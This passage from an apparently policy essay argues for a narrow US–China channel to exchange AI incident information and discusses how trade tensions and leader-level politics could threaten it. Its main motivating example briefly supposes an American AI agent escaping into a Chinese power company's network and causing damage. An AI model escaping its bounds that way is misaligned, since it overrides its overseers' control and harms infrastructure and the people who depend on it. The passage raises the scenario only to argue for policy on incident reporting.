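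These objections are strong against a broad bargain in which one side gives up something valuable, such as chip controls, for promises it can't check, but much weaker against a narrow exchange of information. If an American AI agent escapes into a Chinese power company's network, the United States has a selfish reason to report it, because staying silent could lead to retaliation. China would benefit from listening, because its engineers could use the warning to stop the damage. They could check most of it against their own logs, and a government that sent false alerts would be believed less when it sent a real one.

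The United States and China do not have to settle their rivalry to set up an emergency channel, and managing tensions may be enough. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The September proposal left out export controls, so it gave China no direct relief from them. American officials can limit the risk of delay by continuing to enforce those controls during talks.

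A more practical weakness is that the channel is tied to trade and to the two leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. The meeting went ahead despite new friction over AI chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, an accusation that China called a smear. But in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks and cooperation, including some military contacts, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The present trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The two governments could protect the incident channel by agreeing in writing to keep it open if the truce ends, and by staffing it with people who do not also negotiate tariffs.
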